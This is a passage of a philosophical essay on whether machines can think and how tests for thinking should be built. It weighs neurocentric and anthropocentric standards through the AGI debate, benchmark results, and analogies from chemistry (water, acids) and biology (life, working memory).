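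Block also considered a universal psychology, which would cover every creature with a mind, including Martians. He thought it would escape his dilemma if it were possible, but that researchers would struggle to decide which creatures to study before they had the theory. They might begin, as in other sciences, with the cases people already accept and look for laws that hold for most of them. Block expected the result to depend somewhat on which organisms they discovered first. Some parochialism may therefore be unavoidable at the start, and it does harm only if researchers refuse to revise the standard.

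French does not want to drop every requirement. He denies that intelligence needs human associations, but thinks it needs some network of associations below the level of conscious thought, because the boundaries of concepts shift with the situation. Shoes are not normally food, but someone who hasn't eaten for ten days might count them as food, and nobody could list every such exception in advance. Although humans have such a network, French bases the requirement on what it takes to sort things into categories and draw analogies. A requirement is parochial only if its sole support is that known thinkers meet it, so critics who want to reject this one have to find fault with his argument.

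### A history of wrongful exclusion

In *The Mimicry Trap*, Giorgio Gilestro, a neurobiologist at Imperial College London, gives a historical reason to distrust standards that exclude some kinds of being. He describes a recurring pattern in which people start out convinced that some kind of being can't have a mental capacity. When it does something they would accept as evidence of that capacity in anyone else, they reclassify the performance as imitation, instinct or pattern-matching, so nothing it does could change their minds.

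Gilestro's earliest example is Phillis Wheatley, an enslaved African woman in Boston who was writing accomplished poetry by her early teens. In 1772 printers refused her work because they did not believe an African woman could have written it, and eighteen prominent Bostonians examined her and signed a statement that she had. Thomas Jefferson still wrote that religion had produced a Phillis Wheatley but "could not produce a poet". In Gilestro's account, Jefferson found no technical fault in the poems, and her critics treated her education as a reason to doubt her talent.

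Gilestro finds the same pattern in research on animals. New Caledonian crows bend wire into hooks to reach food, and sceptics attributed such feats first to instinct, then to conditioning and then to a specialised adaptation. Bumblebees that had watched another bee roll a more distant ball to a target for sugar later rolled the nearest ball instead of copying the demonstrator. Some people said this too must come down to simple rules. Gilestro thinks that those who dismiss language models as mere predictors of the next word are repeating the mistake. But he defines intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals in many environments, so his argument would need a further step to apply to thinking.

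This history counts heavily against anthropocentric standards, but much less against the neurocentric one. Wheatley, the crows and the bees all had brains, so requiring a working brain would not have excluded any of them. Wheatley met even the strictest human standard, and her examiners doubted her out of prejudice. Gilestro also quotes the primatologist Frans de Waal's rule that if two related species act alike in similar circumstances, the simplest view is that they have similar motives. That rule depends on the species being related, and machines are not related to humans or other animals.

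Gilestro's examples also include only cases in which people wrongly denied thinking. People have rightly denied that a clock or an abacus was thinking, but nobody records those cases. People have made the opposite mistake too. Hayes and Ford recall that when the early conversation program Eliza appeared, some users found it quite human-like. Gilestro says that his case about language models does not rest on the historical analogy, and that nothing at issue in that debate compares with the wrongs done to enslaved people.

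The record of past mistakes can still change how much a failure should count. Suppose again that nine in ten thinkers pass a test and one in ten non-thinkers do. Someone who gave a machine a 50 per cent chance of being a thinker should lower that to 10 per cent when it fails. If past mistakes persuade her that only half of all thinkers pass, she should lower it only to about 36 per cent. How far she revises her estimate of the thinkers' pass rate should depend on how closely the test resembles those that went wrong.

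Gilestro's remedy is to ask sceptics what would change their minds. They should describe a test that can be run, applies equally to people and animals, and stays fixed once the results come in. Defenders of the neurocentric standard can arguably meet all three conditions by saying in advance that they will accept any machine with a working brain as a thinker. But Gilestro also objects to verdicts based on what a thing is, regardless of what it does, and theirs is one. So they need an independent argument that thinking requires a brain, and we can't judge that argument by past mistakes about beings that had brains.

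## Does it help to say that the test is for thinking, not general intelligence?

Critics of bio-centric standards often point to highly capable machines and say that a test must be faulty if these machines fail it. A defender can reply that the test is for thinking, not general intelligence. General intelligence is the capacity to perform well across a wide range of tasks, by whatever means. Thinking is an activity, and only one possible means of performing well. A very capable machine could therefore fail an accurate test for thinking.

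Eugenia Cheng's comparison of Claude's proof to a helicopter flight up Everest illustrates this reply. Reaching the summit is an achievement, and climbing is one way to do it. A test for climbing should reject the helicopter, even if it can reach more summits than any climber.

Some writers already separate thinking from intelligence, though not to defend a bio-centric test. Leack, in *Can AI think*, draws on Plato and Aristotle to suggest that thinking needs a body and goes beyond reason, whereas "intelligence" now has a logical quality that AI's calculations might replicate. A Forbes article (2025) similarly treats the Turing test as a test for consciousness. It notes that Turing's 1950 paper uses "think" and its cognates 67 times, but "intelligence" only twice after the title.

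Kary and Mahner can't reply that their test is for thinking, not general intelligence, because their own definition of intelligence requires thinking. They suggest defining intelligence as the joint ability to think new ideas, pose new problems, judge which are worth pursuing, understand ideas and solve problems. By this definition, a machine that fails their test is not intelligent either. To use the reply, they would have to accept other people's use of "intelligence" to mean performance alone.

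Many AI researchers already use the human standard to judge general intelligence when they discuss artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually meaning a machine about as generally capable as a person. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose testing systems on ten faculties, including memory, reasoning and social cognition. They would give the same tasks to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education and report what percentage of them the system beats. Because they measure what a system accomplishes and not how, a system could outdo 99 per cent of people at "reasoning" and the result would still not settle whether it had thought. OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", one of the definitions collected in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star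 goal of AI research* (2025).

Not everyone uses "intelligence" this way. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) describes a rival view that genuine intelligence must reproduce human-like cognitive processes. People who hold that view can still distinguish performing well from thinking, but they will need a word other than "intelligence" for the performance.

Four examples show how generality and thinking might vary separately:

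| | Thinks, or arguably does | Thinking doubtful or disputed |
|---|---|---|
| **General** | A person | A very capable system of unknown workings |
| **Narrow** | A crow | A chess program that searches by brute force |

A crow that bends wire into a hook is a good candidate for a thinker, but it would fail nearly all the tasks Burnell and colleagues have in mind. The chess computer Deep Blue could beat almost any human player and do nothing else. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces a ranking that places Deep Blue among narrow systems performing at or above the 99th percentile of skilled adults. Some researchers would object to putting a person in the top row. Yampolskiy (2020) argues in *Human ≠ AGI* that humans are not general intelligences, and quotes the AI researcher Yann LeCun's remark that human intelligence is "nowhere near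 general". But the table requires only that a person can handle a much wider range of tasks than a crow.

The reply depends on whether anything could belong in the top right-hand cell, where a system performs well generally but doesn't think. The crow and the chess program suggest that a narrow performer may or may not think, but they don't show that a general performer could fail to think. Perhaps nothing can do well at so many tasks without thinking, and a test that rejected such a system would then be wrong. Block's table of stored conversations would belong in that cell, but nobody could build it. So the reply shows only that rejecting a capable machine could be correct, not that it is. General performance may still be good evidence of thinking, especially since until recently only people had it.

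### Has artificial general intelligence arrived?

In early 2026 the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen argued in a commentary in *Nature* that artificial general intelligence has arrived. According to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they start from an informal definition of general intelligence as "a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". They admit that any exact threshold would be arbitrary, but think that people clearly have general intelligence and that a pocket calculator clearly lacks it, however well it calculates.

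Chen and his co-authors look for breadth across subjects and depth within them. As Johnson explains in an article for the University of California, they sort the evidence into tiers. The lowest requires basic literacy and adequate conversation, and the next requires gold-medal performance in olympiads and PhD-level problem-solving in several fields. They think leading language models have reached both. They don't ask for the revolutionary discoveries of the highest tier, which few people make. They also don't look for a human-like mechanism, because we judge other people by their conversation and problem-solving without trying to "peer inside their heads".

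In the discussion at Daily Nous, the philosopher Tim Maudlin raised the same objection as Block, that a look-up table could give the right answers without being intelligent. He thinks we call other people intelligent because we have good reason to believe they produce their answers in much the same way we do. Part of that reason is knowing that they have normal human brains and aren't cheating with a phone. He compared the judgement to seeing at a glance that the fruit in a grocery shop was grown, not manufactured. If we learnt that many people had been making imitation fruit, a glance would no longer be enough.

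The fruit example is a good argument about evidence. A language model learns from human writing, so it may produce human-like answers whether or not it thinks, and those answers are weaker evidence of thinking than the same answers from a creature that had never read human writing. *What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* similarly argues that behaviour is useless as a guide when developers design models to pass behavioural tests. "Useless" is too strong, since a test can include problems unlike anything in the training material. The fruit example helps less in deciding what thinking is. Whether a fruit was grown is by definition a question about its origin, but people disagree about whether a machine's origin matters to whether it thinks.

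Maudlin also claimed that language models prove that an unintelligent system can give generally good answers without being larger than the visible universe. If he is right, they belong in the top right-hand cell of the table. But his claim assumes that the models are unintelligent, which Chen and his co-authors deny.

Much of this disagreement comes from using "intelligence" in two senses. Chen and his co-authors define it by the tasks a system can do, while Maudlin uses it for something closer to thinking. Someone could consistently agree with them that language models can do almost all of the tasks, and with Maudlin that the models don't do them the way people do.

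However, the commentary's supporters do not always keep to the definition by tasks. Johnson quotes Belkin as saying that there are "more kinds of minds than we had previously entertained", but a list of tasks cannot support that conclusion without some theory connecting tasks with minds. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, objects that the claim that AGI has arrived derives from functionalism. That is a fair objection to a conclusion about minds, but counting the tasks a system can do does not require functionalism.

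Other objections are about general intelligence. Daniel Story wrote at Daily Nous that since the definition refers to what humans can do, it is odd to call it "anthropocentric bias" when critics ask for bodily skills such as motor control. His point affects which tasks count, and he could make it without any view about thinking. Will Conner suggested that general intelligence requires a system to form new goals in unfamiliar situations. The commentary compares current models to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when asked, and holds that this is enough for intelligence, but Conner wanted more argument for that claim.

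Elisa Freschi pointed out that a child learns a language from far fewer examples than a language model needs. The commentary's answer is that a chess master who took ten years to learn plays as well as one who took a year. That is a reasonable answer about achievement, but it doesn't show that the two players choose their moves the same way. If the question is whether language models think, Freschi's observation may be a clue that something different happens inside them than inside a child.

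*Turing cycles* (2026), a short response to the commentary, criticizes the commentary's question more than its argument, and objects to its shift from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence". The choice of term matters because people who agree about what a system can do may still disagree about whether to call it AGI.

This happened again in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. The ARC Prize Foundation had tested the model on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules and goals a system must work out without instructions (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*). The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 62.7 per cent with its standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. With another harness, which preserved the model's hidden reasoning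 between requests, the score was 99.9 per cent. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, OpenAI declared the AGI era based on the higher score, while ARC Prize said that it was not claiming AGI. Yet the foundation's Greg Kamradt, whom OpenAI quotes, had called the model "a meaningful step change".

Astra's scores with the two harnesses differ by 37 points, but that alone doesn't show that it thinks with one and not with the other. Burnell and colleagues recognise a related drawback of testing whole systems, which is that a better harness makes a model seem more intelligent, as if a calculator made a person more intelligent. ARC Prize's description of how Astra played is more useful for judging whether it thinks. Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact symbolic models, with logical rules for how things worked and a shorthand of its own. This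 seems to be better evidence of forming and using ideas than a high score is, though a defender of the neurocentric standard would say that it only resembles what brains do.

### Other ways to climb

Saying that the test is for thinking answers critics who complain that it misses intelligent systems, because a machine could be intelligent and still not think. *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) holds that a valid test should capture intelligence "and not some related quantity". A defender can likewise argue that a test for thinking should capture thinking and not general performance. But the survey also requires that a test have no bias towards any species, and a test for thinking could have such a bias too.

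A club of mountaineers might base a test for climbing on its own members and require boots and a rope. The test would rightly reject a helicopter, but it would also reject a mountain goat. The club couldn't justify rejecting the goat by saying that the test is for climbing and not for reaching summits, because the goat does climb, only in a different way from the members.

Critics of bio-centric standards can say that a thinking machine might be like the goat. Turing had the same worry about his own game. Block's Martians would be another example, and saying that the test is for thinking doesn't explain why it should reject them.

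If anything, the reply makes this problem harder for its defenders. Someone measuring performance can ignore how a system works, but someone testing for a particular activity must say which differences in how it works matter. There may be many such differences. Burnell and colleagues expect to find cognitive processes in artificial systems that humans don't have. Bergen, whom Johnson quotes, says that language models learned about the world "through processes unlike human learning", and that nobody has a detailed account of how their abilities emerged.

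These differences don't settle whether the models think. In the University of Cincinnati article *AI not intelligent like its maker* (2023), the philosopher Anthony Chemero grants that AI is intelligent but denies that it can be intelligent the way humans are. Leack similarly suggests that without a body, AI may not think "the way humans do". Both claims leave open the possibility that a machine thinks in another way. In *Why ChatGPT doesn't think*, Stoljar and Zhang (2024) argue that ChatGPT doesn't think in any way, because thinkers are by nature rational. Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026) reply in *How LLMs Might Think* that language models might think purely by association.

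Maudlin's account has a similar gap. He requires a thing to produce its answers in "appropriately similar ways" to ours, but he doesn't require neurons. He finds it more plausible to attribute intelligence to a silicon-based alien than to a present-day computer, because the alien would presumably have evolved somewhat as we did. To apply his standard to a machine, we would need to know which similarities are appropriate and why a similar evolutionary history should be one of them.

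### Settling it by definition

A defender could avoid the goat problem by stipulating that "thinking" means what certain animals do with their brains. No machine without a brain could then think, and no critic could produce a counterexample, but nobody would have learnt anything about what machines do. Similarly, if a food regulator reserves the word "milk" for what animals produce, oat drink isn't milk, but nobody has learnt anything about what it contains.

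The two sides can test whether their dispute is merely verbal by trying to continue it without the word "thinking". If they agree about what a machine can do, what happens inside it, and how it differs from a brain, and disagree only about whether to call this thinking, the dispute is merely verbal. If the defender also predicts that the machine will fail at some kind of planning that animals manage, they also disagree about what it can do, and an experiment could show who is right.

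Kary and Mahner accuse their opponents of creating minds by decree, so they should not want to rule machine minds out by decree either. A definition that favours machines has the same problem. *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment* (2024) credits Turing's test with helping to move AI research away from unproductive debates about the meaning of words. But it also describes "the Turing definition of thinking" as conquering new territory each time a machine takes over a task that once required human intelligence. If doing such tasks counts as thinking by definition, the critic of machine thinking loses the argument without learning anything about machines.

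A stipulated definition may still be convenient, for instance to a biologist who wants a name for what animals do. But it doesn't answer a critic who meant the word in a wider sense. Telling her that a robot doesn't think would only tell her that it has no animal brain, which she already knew.

### Does thinking have a biological nature?

The defender can make the more ambitious claim that thinking is a natural kind whose nature is biological. A natural kind is a class whose members share an underlying nature that explains the features by which people recognise them. Fool's gold can look like gold, but it is made of different atoms. Similarly, a machine might produce the results of thinking without having the underlying nature of thinking. Research could show that this claim is false, so it is not a choice about words.

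Kary and Mahner offer some evidence for it. They compare the identification of thought with brain processes to the physicist James Clerk Maxwell's identification of light with electromagnetic waves. Scientists accepted his proposal because it rested on theory and experiment, explained how light works and led to precise predictions. Kary and Mahner say brain research is also explaining how thought works, and has led to successful predictions and brought valuable results in psychiatry and neurosurgery. They wrote in 2002 that the proposal that thinking is computation had led to no decisive predictions.

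This is good evidence that animals think with their brains, but the comparison with light doesn't support restricting thinking to brains. Maxwell identified light with a kind of wave, not with the sun or the flames that produced it. So lasers, which didn't exist in his time, also produce light. An equally successful theory of thinking might describe a process that things other than brains could also carry out.

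To show that thinking is biological by nature, researchers would need to find a process that thinking animals share, use it to explain how those animals reason and plan, and then show that the process can't occur without living tissue. Kary and Mahner's evidence is mostly about how brains produce thought. They rely largely on their rule of thumb about materials to support the claim that nothing else could produce it, but that rule concerns what people can build, not what thinking is.

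## Should a test reflect only the known exemplars of a property?

A test for thinking has to start with things that people already agree can think. The neurocentric standard that Kary and Mahner defend stays close to those cases, since a new candidate counts as a thinker only if it has a working brain, as all the accepted thinkers do. Chemists and biologists have also had to decide how far to go beyond the cases they began with, and sometimes they had good reasons to go far.

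### Water and jade

In the 1970s Putnam and another American philosopher, Saul Kripke, argued that people can use the word for a natural kind without knowing what its members have in common. Suppose someone teaches a child the word "water" by pointing to a glass and saying "this liquid is water". On Putnam's account, the word applies to anything that is the same liquid as most of what the community calls water, and finding out what makes something the same liquid may take a great deal of research. If the glass contains gin, the lesson fails, but the word keeps its meaning because most of the other samples are water.

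Putnam supported this with a thought experiment about Twin Earth, a planet almost exactly like Earth except that the liquid in its lakes has a complicated chemical formula, which he shortened to XYZ. The liquid looks and tastes like water, it quenches thirst, and people there call it "water". In 1750 no chemist on either planet could have told the two liquids apart. Putnam concluded that a visitor from Earth who called XYZ water that year would still have been wrong, because it wasn't the liquid people on Earth had been calling water.

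If he is right, what a word refers to depends on the speaker's surroundings as well as on what the speaker has in mind. Philosophers call this view externalism, and one quoted in the New Statesman (2025) says, "We're all externalists now." They agree less about Kripke's further claim that a kind has its underlying nature essentially, so that nothing in any possible world could be water without being H2O. *Externalism without Essentialism* rejects that claim because it doesn't fit how scientists classify things, and argues that Putnam's verdict on Twin Earth depends on it. A test for thinking needs only the more modest claim that people can pick out a kind by its samples, study the samples, and discover that they were wrong about what else belongs to the kind.

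Cleland and Chyba (2002), in *Defining ‘Life’*, describe how this happened with water. Before chemists had a molecular theory, people could define water only by listing properties such as being wet, odourless, tasteless and thirst-quenching, and nobody could settle which were essential. Identifying water as H2O settled the question. That definition also covers steam and forms of ice that exist only at high pressure, which someone who knew water only as a liquid would hardly recognise.

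Research can also remove members from a kind or split it in two. In the seventeenth century, scholars debated whether bats were birds. They knew little about the physiology of either, and bats seemed more like birds than like rodents. People used "jade" for two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, until chemical analysis and microscopes showed that they were different. Thinking might turn out to be split in the same way. If planning in octopuses and planning in people had nothing important in common, researchers would have to replace the question of whether a machine thinks with two questions.

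Pointing at a sample also doesn't settle which of its properties is meant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a person who points at a red block and names it may mean its colour, its hardness or something else. Putnam's teacher avoids this problem by saying "this liquid", and someone who points to a chess player and says "this is thinking" needs a similar word. Kary and Mahner's supporters would say "this brain process", while functionalists would say something like "this way of relating ideas". On the first reading, a machine that seems to think may be like XYZ, which only resembles water, while on the second it may be like steam, which is water in another form. Putnam's account doesn't help with this choice, but it implies that people can use the word "thinking" competently and still be wrong about which machines think.

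### How chemists extended the concept of acid

People first recognised acids by their sour taste, their power to corrode, and later their effect on litmus. Antoine Lavoisier thought they all contained oxygen, which he named from the Greek for "acid generator". Nitric and sulphuric acid do contain it, but hydrochloric acid contains only hydrogen and chlorine, apart from the water it is dissolved in. Chemists could have kept Lavoisier's theory and stopped classing hydrochloric acid as an acid. *Are Acids Natural Kinds?* (Thyssen, 2023) recounts that Humphry Davy and others instead proposed hydrogen as the common ingredient. Many of the known exemplars contained oxygen, but that was not why they were acids.

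Many compounds contain hydrogen without being acidic. The Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius explained the difference by what happens when substances break up in water into electrically charged particles called ions. He defined an acid as a substance that increases the concentration of hydrogen ions in water. This definition includes hydrochloric acid, which didn't fit Lavoisier's theory.

A hydrogen ion is a proton. In 1923 Johannes Brønsted and Thomas Lowry independently treated the transfer of a proton between molecules as the essential step, and an acid as whatever gives up the proton. The reaction no longer had to take place in water. Hydrogen chloride gas, for example, can give a proton to ammonia gas. Water itself became an acid in some reactions, because it can also give a proton to ammonia, although pure water is neutral by Arrhenius's definition.

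The American chemist Gilbert Lewis went further in the same year. A proton attaches to ammonia by sharing a pair of electrons that the ammonia already had, so Lewis defined an acid as something that accepts a pair of electrons. This definition included boron trifluoride, a gas that contains no hydrogen. Its boron atom has six outer electrons and room for two more, so it can bond to ammonia as a proton does. Lewis had put his definition in the middle of a book about something else, and chemists paid little attention until he published a paper with examples in 1938.

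Each of these extensions relied on a theory of why the familiar acids behave as they do. Chemists knew how a proton reacts with ammonia and saw that boron trifluoride could react in the same way, so they could classify it as an acid without tasting it. A chemist who insisted that acids must contain hydrogen because every known acid did would have made much the same mistake as Lavoisier, who thought they must contain oxygen.

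According to *Acidity* (2022), pH, the standard laboratory measure of acidity, corresponds directly only to the Brønsted–Lowry concept. A chemist who relied on pH alone could therefore miss an acid in Lewis's sense. *Acidity* also argues that these two modern definitions have never been unified, and that the everyday idea of an acid holds the concept together.

Other philosophers question the extension to Lewis's acids. Ian Hacking thought the concept had split into two natural kinds. Hasok Chang argues that by Lewis's definition hydrochloric acid isn't an acid but a combination of an acid, the proton, and a base, chloride. That would be awkward, since hydrochloric acid is one of the exemplars chemists started with. Thyssen, following the chemist William Luder, answers that the hydrogen bonds to a water molecule as it leaves the chlorine, so hydrogen chloride gives up a proton and accepts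 a pair of electrons in a single step. He concludes that all acids share one structural feature, an empty, low-energy place that a pair of electrons can occupy.

If Thyssen is right, Lewis's theory covers the old acids as well as the new ones, which is a good reason to accept it. A theory that counted boron trifluoride as an acid but not hydrochloric acid would need much stronger support. Similarly, a theory that counted some machine as thinking but excluded most human planning would probably be about something other than thinking.

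The dispute also bears on functionalism, because people classify acids by what they do, as functionalists classify minds. Thyssen uses a criterion from the philosophers Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro, who hold that two things do a job in different ways only if the differences between them affect how they do it. A double-lever corkscrew and a waiter's corkscrew work differently, but two double-lever corkscrews of different colours don't. By this criterion, a silicon part that did everything a neuron does for thought would do the job in the same way, while a machine that reached the same conclusions by a different process would do it differently. To say which differences between a machine and a brain matter, researchers need to know how the brain does the job.

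### One example of life

Chemists could compare many unrelated acids, but biologists who want to define life have only one example, because everything now known to be alive descends from a single ancestor. Cleland (2019), in *Challenges for a Universal Theory of Life*, calls this the "N = 1 problem". However many species biologists study, the features those species share may be accidents of descent. Cleland reports that biochemists have found significant ways in which life could differ from the familiar kind at the molecular level. Astrobiologists have also explored how something might metabolise and reproduce using compounds based on elements other than carbon.

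Primordial Scoop's *Universal Theory of Life, a debate* (2021) concludes that any list of conditions for life probably records only what people find important in the one example they have. Kary and Mahner offer such a list, in which all living systems can make proteins from genetic templates, move substances across membranes and convert energy in certain ways. By their rule, an organism without proteins on another planet would not count as alive until somebody proved that it shared an essential characteristic with life on Earth.

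Shorter definitions also have problems. Cleland and Chyba say that definitions based on metabolism cannot easily exclude fire, and those based on thermodynamics cannot easily exclude crystals. One popular definition, "Life is a self-sustained chemical system capable of undergoing Darwinian evolution," seems to exclude mules because they are sterile. Someone might reply that a mule is a living thing without being an example of life, but Cleland and Chyba want a reason for this distinction other than protecting the definition. They think such arguments will continue until biologists have a theory of living systems comparable to the molecular theory of water. They also allow that life may not be a natural kind, in which case people can only choose how to use the word. Thinking may not be a natural kind either, and research on brains would then never settle which things the word applies to.

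The search for life on Mars shows how much can depend on a test when there is no such theory. In 1976 two Viking landers examined Martian soil. One experiment looked for signs of microbial metabolism. The head of the biology team later wrote that scientists would almost certainly have taken its data as evidence of life if they hadn't had the results of the other experiments. But another instrument, which heated the soil and looked for organic molecules, found none. That instrument wasn't designed to detect life, but its result did much to persuade scientists that there wasn't any. Cleland and Chyba cite later work suggesting that it would have missed about a million bacterial cells in each gram of soil.

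This doesn't mean that there was life in the soil, since chemical reactions could also explain the first experiment's result. A narrow focus on Earth life wasn't the instrument's main fault either, because it could have missed even bacteria like those on Earth. But a negative result is weak evidence unless researchers know how often a real case would produce one, and they had no examples of unfamiliar life to test.

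*Life and life only* proposes avoiding the problem by treating life on Earth as one individual, consisting of the common ancestor and all its descendants, rather than as one instance of a kind. Things that resemble it could still be called "life" when that was useful. A defender of the neurocentric standard could similarly use "thinking" as a name for what one family of animals does. That position would be consistent, but it would leave open whether a machine does anything of the same sort.

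One example can still support some conclusions about life, if the reason for them applies beyond that example. As a cell grows, its volume increases faster than its surface area, so a cell that takes in everything it needs through its surface can't grow without limit. That would hold on Mars too, because it follows from geometry and not from the history of cells on Earth.

### Thinkers with a shared ancestry

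Researchers on thinking have a better sample than researchers on life in one respect. Vertebrates and octopuses evolved complex brains separately, from a distant ancestor that probably had only a simple nervous system. If both groups think, a feature that each evolved separately is more likely to have something to do with thinking than one that both inherited. But both groups inherited neurons and metabolism, so the comparison is less help in judging whether thinking requires those.

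The number of thinking species that share a property can be misleading evidence that the property matters to thinking. Suppose a property has nothing to do with thinking and occurs in half of all lineages. If ten thinking species came from ten unrelated lineages, the chance that all of them would have the property is (1/2)^10, or one in 1,024. Finding it in all ten would therefore suggest that it mattered. If the ten descended from one ancestor and no descendant lost the property, the chance would be one in two, and adding an eleventh relative would not change it. For neurons, the sample of thinking animals is close to the second case.

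Separate evolution is also limited as evidence. Evolution modifies what an animal already has, and both groups started with neurons, so they would have evolved brains made of neurons even if another material, such as silicon, could have worked as well.

### An urn sampled from one side

Another weakness of the sample of thinkers is where people looked. The problem is like drawing balls from an urn with a partition down the middle and an opening only on the left. If someone draws 100 balls and they are all red, she can be fairly confident that the next ball from the left will be red, but what she can conclude about the right depends on how the urn was filled. Her draws are evidence about both sides if somebody mixed the balls before putting in the partition, but they may not be evidence about the right if different people filled the two sides.

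Until recently every serious candidate for thinking was an animal, so every thinker people found was bound to be an animal, whether or not other things could think. This record is therefore very weak evidence that only animals can think. The evidence would be stronger if people had examined a thousand machines as complex as brains, using a method that could recognise a thinking machine, and had found that none of them thought.

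One could object that people have found no thought in the things around them that aren't animals, such as rivers, stones and clocks. That is good evidence that thinking doesn't turn up in just any object, but much weaker evidence about devices that engineers build to think. Kary and Mahner themselves remark that no wheels occur in nature, and it would be wrong to infer from this that nobody could make one.

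Engineers have now built machines that many people consider serious candidates for thinking, so balls can be drawn from the right side of the urn too. But people disagree about whether these machines think, as if onlookers could not agree on the colour of the first ball drawn from that side. Nobody can use that ball to decide whether the two sides are alike.

### Going on without a theory

A defender of the neurocentric standard can accept all of this and reply that it doesn't help the critic either. A one-sided sample gives no reason to think there are red balls on the other side. If nobody has a theory of thinking, the exemplars are the only evidence, and anyone who goes beyond them is guessing. This is the basis for the charge that wider definitions are ad hoc. Starting from brains also doesn't commit a researcher to stopping there, since Kary and Mahner treat definitions as hypotheses.

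They add a principle they call lawfulness, which says that the special properties of a complex system arise lawfully from the properties of its parts and how they fit together, so nobody can produce thought out of just any material. This is a good reason to reject the view that materials never matter. But a lawful connection between neurons and thinking doesn't rule out one between something else and thinking, just as a proton's lawful reaction with ammonia doesn't rule out boron trifluoride's.

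The defender's answer is therefore a good reason for caution about machines. But it doesn't support the claim that nothing without a brain thinks, because that claim is about cases the sample didn't cover. Anyone who makes it needs a theory as much as the critic does.

Kary and Mahner's discussion of carbon is a model of what such a theory could do. They argue that only carbon atoms readily join with one another into the long, branching chains that living things need. Silicon and oxygen can form similar chains, but the bonds take so much more energy to break that they consider them unsuitable at the temperatures found on Earth. Their chemistry may need revision, but this is the right kind of argument for a restriction because it shows what carbon contributes and where the restriction might not hold, namely at other temperatures. Anyone making a comparable argument for neurons would have to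 identify what neurons contribute to reasoning or planning and show why nothing else could contribute it.

These cases support the same rule for tests of thinking as for tests of acids. A test should start from the known examples, and a theory of what they share should determine how far it extends beyond them. Such a theory may include machines, exclude them, or divide thinking into several kinds. Until researchers have one, it is reasonable to look in a machine for a property that all known thinkers share. But the lack of that property should count against the machine only to the extent that there is reason to believe thinking depends on it, beyond the fact that animals have it.

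## Which features of biological thinkers matter to thinking?

Thinking animals share many features. They consist of cells, need food, heal after injuries and remember where things are. Nobody would look for all of these in a machine, so anyone who proposes a bio-centric test has to pick some. They also have to decide how much detail to describe those features in, and this choice can settle whether a machine passes before anybody has examined it.

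### Three descriptions of working memory

A person doing Turing's sum, 34957 plus 70764, in her head has to remember the digits she has already worked out while she adds the next pair. She does this with what psychologists call working memory.

Working memory, described as a capacity, is the ability to keep a small amount of information available for a short time and use it in a task. Almost every computer has this ability, and so does a pocket calculator, which keeps the first number while the user enters the second.

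If working memory is described as a control process, it includes choosing what to keep, protecting it from distraction, and discarding it when the goal changes. By this description, a calculator doesn't have working memory, because it keeps whatever the user types. A delivery robot might have it if it kept its destination while finding a way round a blocked corridor, and discarded the destination when someone cancelled the order.

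A neuroscientist might instead describe working memory as activity in particular neurons, such as cells in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the mammalian brain, that keep firing while a monkey waits to act on something it has seen. By that description, only a machine with living neurons of the right sort could have working memory, and ravens would lack it because birds have no prefrontal cortex. Someone could widen the description to include similar firing elsewhere in the brain, but that firing would count as similar because it does the same job, and a description of the job need not mention neurons. Even in people, the relevant neurons are hard to identify. Barton and Barrett (2025), in *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence*, cite an analysis of brain scans in which areas usually classed as visual also took part in working memory.

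The best description of working memory depends on what someone wants to explain. A doctor needs to know about the neurons to explain why a drug makes patients forgetful. A teacher who wonders why an interruption ruins a child's sum needs to know about the control process. A test for thinking needs a description that shows how working memory helps a thinker to reason or plan. A description of the control process seems to do this best, because reasoning depends on having the right information available at the right step. A defender of the neurocentric standard would have to show that neurons contribute something to reasoning besides this control.

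### Does thinking require life?

Some philosophers think that lists of abilities leave out the most important fact about thinkers, that they are alive. In 1980 John Searle argued that no computer understands anything merely by running a program. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room, using an English rulebook to match incoming Chinese characters with outgoing ones. People outside take him for a Chinese speaker, although he understands none of the characters. Searle held that a computer running a program is in the same position.

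Searle attributed the man's understanding of English to his being an organism whose biological structure can, under certain conditions, cause perception, understanding and learning. He considered it an empirical question whether a different chemistry could also produce a mind, like the question of whether something other than chlorophyll could carry out photosynthesis.

The best-known reply to the Chinese room is that the whole system might understand Chinese even though the man inside it doesn't. Other critics complain that Searle appeals to the brain's causal powers without identifying them, which allowed Pinker to locate them in the connections between neurons. Searle's comparison with photosynthesis has the same problem. Chemists can define photosynthesis without mentioning chlorophyll, as the use of light to make sugars from water and carbon dioxide, so they can ask whether another pigment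 would do the job. Without a similar account of understanding, someone testing a machine for the brain's causal powers wouldn't know what to look for.

Thomas Fuchs, a German psychiatrist and philosopher, wrote in 2022 that "only living beings are conscious, sensing, feeling, or thinking". An organism has to keep conditions such as its temperature and energy supply within limits, and Fuchs holds that the primary function of consciousness is to help it do this through hunger, thirst, pain and pleasure. He thinks these feelings give an animal a bodily sense of being alive, on which all its higher mental functions depend. He concludes that machines can't think because they have no life to maintain.

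According to Schlicht (2018), in *Does Separating Intentionality From Mental Representation Imply Radical Enactivism?*, the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio similarly traces the sense of self to brain structures that monitor the body and keep its chemistry in balance. Damasio also thinks that the brain maps the outside world through changes in the eyes, ears and skin. If he is right, human thinking grew out of looking after a body. It would take a further argument to show that a thinker that had never had bodily needs, such as hunger, couldn't recognize a checkmate. Fuchs's argument also depends on consciousness, so it doesn't cover unconscious thinking.

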